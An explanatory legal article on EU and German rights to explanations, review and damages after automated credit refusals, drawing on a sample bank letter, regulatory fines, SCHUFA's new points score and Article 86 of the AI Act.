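> On 1 December 2026, our software refused your application for a loan of €5,000 over four years. We lend only if the credit agency estimates the likelihood of repayment at 94 per cent or more, and its estimate for you was 91 per cent. The agency starts from 95 per cent, the average for loan applicants, and adjusted this figure because of three entries about you. An unpaid phone bill of €80, due on 1 September 2026, lowered it by 5 points, because people with unpaid bills have failed to repay loans more often. The phone company reported the bill after two reminders. A loan that you repaid on time in 2023 raised the estimate by 2 points, and a credit card that you opened in May 2026 lowered it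 by 1 point. Without the unpaid bill, the estimate would have been 96 per cent and we would have approved the loan. Without the new credit card, it would have been 92 per cent, which is still too low. Your income was not the reason for the refusal, as the monthly instalment of €117 is about 6 per cent of the €2,100 you entered and our limit is 35 per cent. If an entry is wrong or you disagree with our decision, you can tell us, and an employee will then review your application and can approve the loan.

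The woman can see from the letter what the software did with her data and where to start if she wants to contest the result, even though the letter contains no formula. It does include the bank's cut-off. A bank that regards the cut-off as a secret would have to submit it to the authority or court instead of leaving it out.

The calculation is harder if the agency's model scores combinations of data, because each entry then has no fixed number of points. A new credit card might lower the score by 1 point for somebody with a long record of punctual payments and by 6 points for somebody with an unpaid bill. The agency can still run the model again without the unpaid bill and report the new score, which is the kind of information the CJEU suggested. That score holds only if everything else in the record stays the same, and the agency should state this in its letter.

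### Fines for refusals without reasons

The Berlin data-protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023. The bank had used software to refuse a credit card to a customer with a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring process. He therefore could not tell which data had led to the refusal or contest it effectively.

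Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company's software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit, and that the company did not adequately explain the refusals when they asked. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedure, and the company accepted the fine.

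Both authorities punished the failure to give explanations, so a bank can face a fine even if an exception allows its software to refuse customers. An applicant who receives a standard reply can complain to the authority without proving that she should have received the card.

### SCHUFA's score with twelve criteria

SCHUFA switched to a new score in spring 2026. According to PPC Land, it replaced more than 250 possible factors with twelve published criteria, each worth a set number of points, and people can add up their own score. The criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card, how long they have lived at their address and how often companies have asked about them.

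This is more than C-203/22 requires for the calculation itself. Someone who knows how many points she has for her credit card can work out how the other entries affect her total without relying on a letter from SCHUFA.

Consumers still complain about their SCHUFA scores. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) evaluated accounts from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's ratings had fallen from "excellent" to "acceptable" although nothing in their finances had changed. A man with more than €300,000 available and no debts received 695 points and felt that the score had harmed him. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider, and a 22-year-old objected that the criteria treated normal features of his age as risks.

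The federation chose particularly striking cases, so these do not show how common such problems are. A fall in the rating is also weak evidence of a mistake because, as SCHUFA had pointed out, the old and new scores are not directly comparable. The man's savings probably made no difference because SCHUFA does not record what people own. One sentence explaining this would have helped him more than the points table.

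The complaints about how SCHUFA responds are more serious. Some people received only general remarks or no reply. One man wanted to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address and learned that he would have to pay for an official certificate. Another asked for a review and, by his account, heard only that his score was correct and could not be changed.

Even a perfect points table does not show what score a particular bank or phone company requires, or whether that company uses a different score. vzbv asks how people can find out what effect their score has on a contract, how lawmakers will ensure that the new rules cover all external scores, and how people can have unusual circumstances considered.

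The left-wing party Die Linke argued in parliament that the new score does not solve the underlying problem, because it still depends on statistical assumptions that are hard to follow. The federal government's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) pointed to the stronger rights under § 37a. The government had no information of its own about how many agency records are wrong, but it is funding a study of a "fair open credit scoring" system until the end of 2026.

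### What the reviewer has to do

Suppose the woman who received the sample letter contests the refusal and asks for an employee to review it. She also states her view, which is that she cancelled the phone contract in July and told the company so when the first reminder arrived. She has now used all three rights in Article 22(3).

The employee should first check her evidence. If she disputed the bill in time, § 37a does not allow the agency to count it just because reminders were sent. The agency then has to correct the score to 96 per cent, and the bank can approve the loan. She should also write to the agency, because the entry can still harm her at other banks after one bank has corrected it.

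If the bill was correct, the employee still has to consider the rest of the applicant's case. Under the WP251 guidelines, that includes anything the applicant has added. Her account statements might show that she forgot one bill during a stay in hospital and paid all the others on time. The employee may refuse the loan again, since the right to contest a decision does not entitle the applicant to a loan.

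The GDPR does not expressly require reasons for the decision made after a challenge, but a reply that merely repeats the first decision would make the challenge almost useless. SCHUFA reportedly answered that the score was correct and could not change. If the score had led to a refusal, that answer would not be a proper review.

If the bank relied on an exception that did not apply, even a careful review at this stage does not make the automated refusal lawful.

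### The explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies if a company bases a decision on a high-risk AI system, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person affected thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

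| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Solely automated | Solely automated or taken by a person with the help of AI |
| Technology | Any automated processing | Most high-risk AI systems listed in the Act |
| Who explains | The controller, including a credit agency | The company that uses the AI system and takes the decision |
| Content | How the process used the person's data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

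Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The typical case is therefore a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading an AI system's assessment. The GDPR's right to an explanation may not help the applicant because a person made the decision, but Article 86 would. Borrowers need Article 86 less because consumer credit law already entitles them to an explanation when software contributed to a credit check.

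Article 86 of the AI Act also has a gap. If SCHUFA uses an AI system to calculate a score, and a landlord buys the score and decides whether to accept a tenant, it is doubtful whether either of them has to explain the decision. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision, and might do the same here. However, a fixed points table such as SCHUFA's may not be an AI system at all.

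Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (October 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so people may not be able to rely on it until the postponed rules on those systems apply in December 2027.

### Damages

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person can claim compensation from a controller for financial loss and for non-material damage such as distress. She has to prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them. The CJEU does not require the damage to be serious, but a breach alone is not enough. The award is meant to compensate her, so a court may not increase it to punish the controller.

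Financial loss is often hard to prove. If the woman accepted 11 per cent interest instead of the advertised 6, she paid about €570 more over four years. To recover that money, she would have to show that she would have got the lower rate without the breach. That is fairly easy if the agency counted a bill it should have left out, but difficult if the only breach was that no employee considered her application.

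German courts have awarded modest sums for non-material damage. The Bayreuth regional court awarded €3,000 because automated processing can make people feel powerless when they can neither understand nor control it. According to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*, the Bremen regional court awarded €1,000 to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his score. The headline overstates the law, because companies may refuse contracts on the basis of an automated score if an exception applies.

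Such awards may often be lower, as a case decided on 28 January 2025 suggests. In *Haftung bei Verstoß gegen die Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof left in place an award of €500 against a mobile operator that had passed a customer's data to SCHUFA. That case concerned the disclosure of data, so it does not determine how much a court should award for an unexplained refusal. Someone who asked for reasons, received none and missed out on a flat has a stronger claim than someone who received a full explanation within a month.
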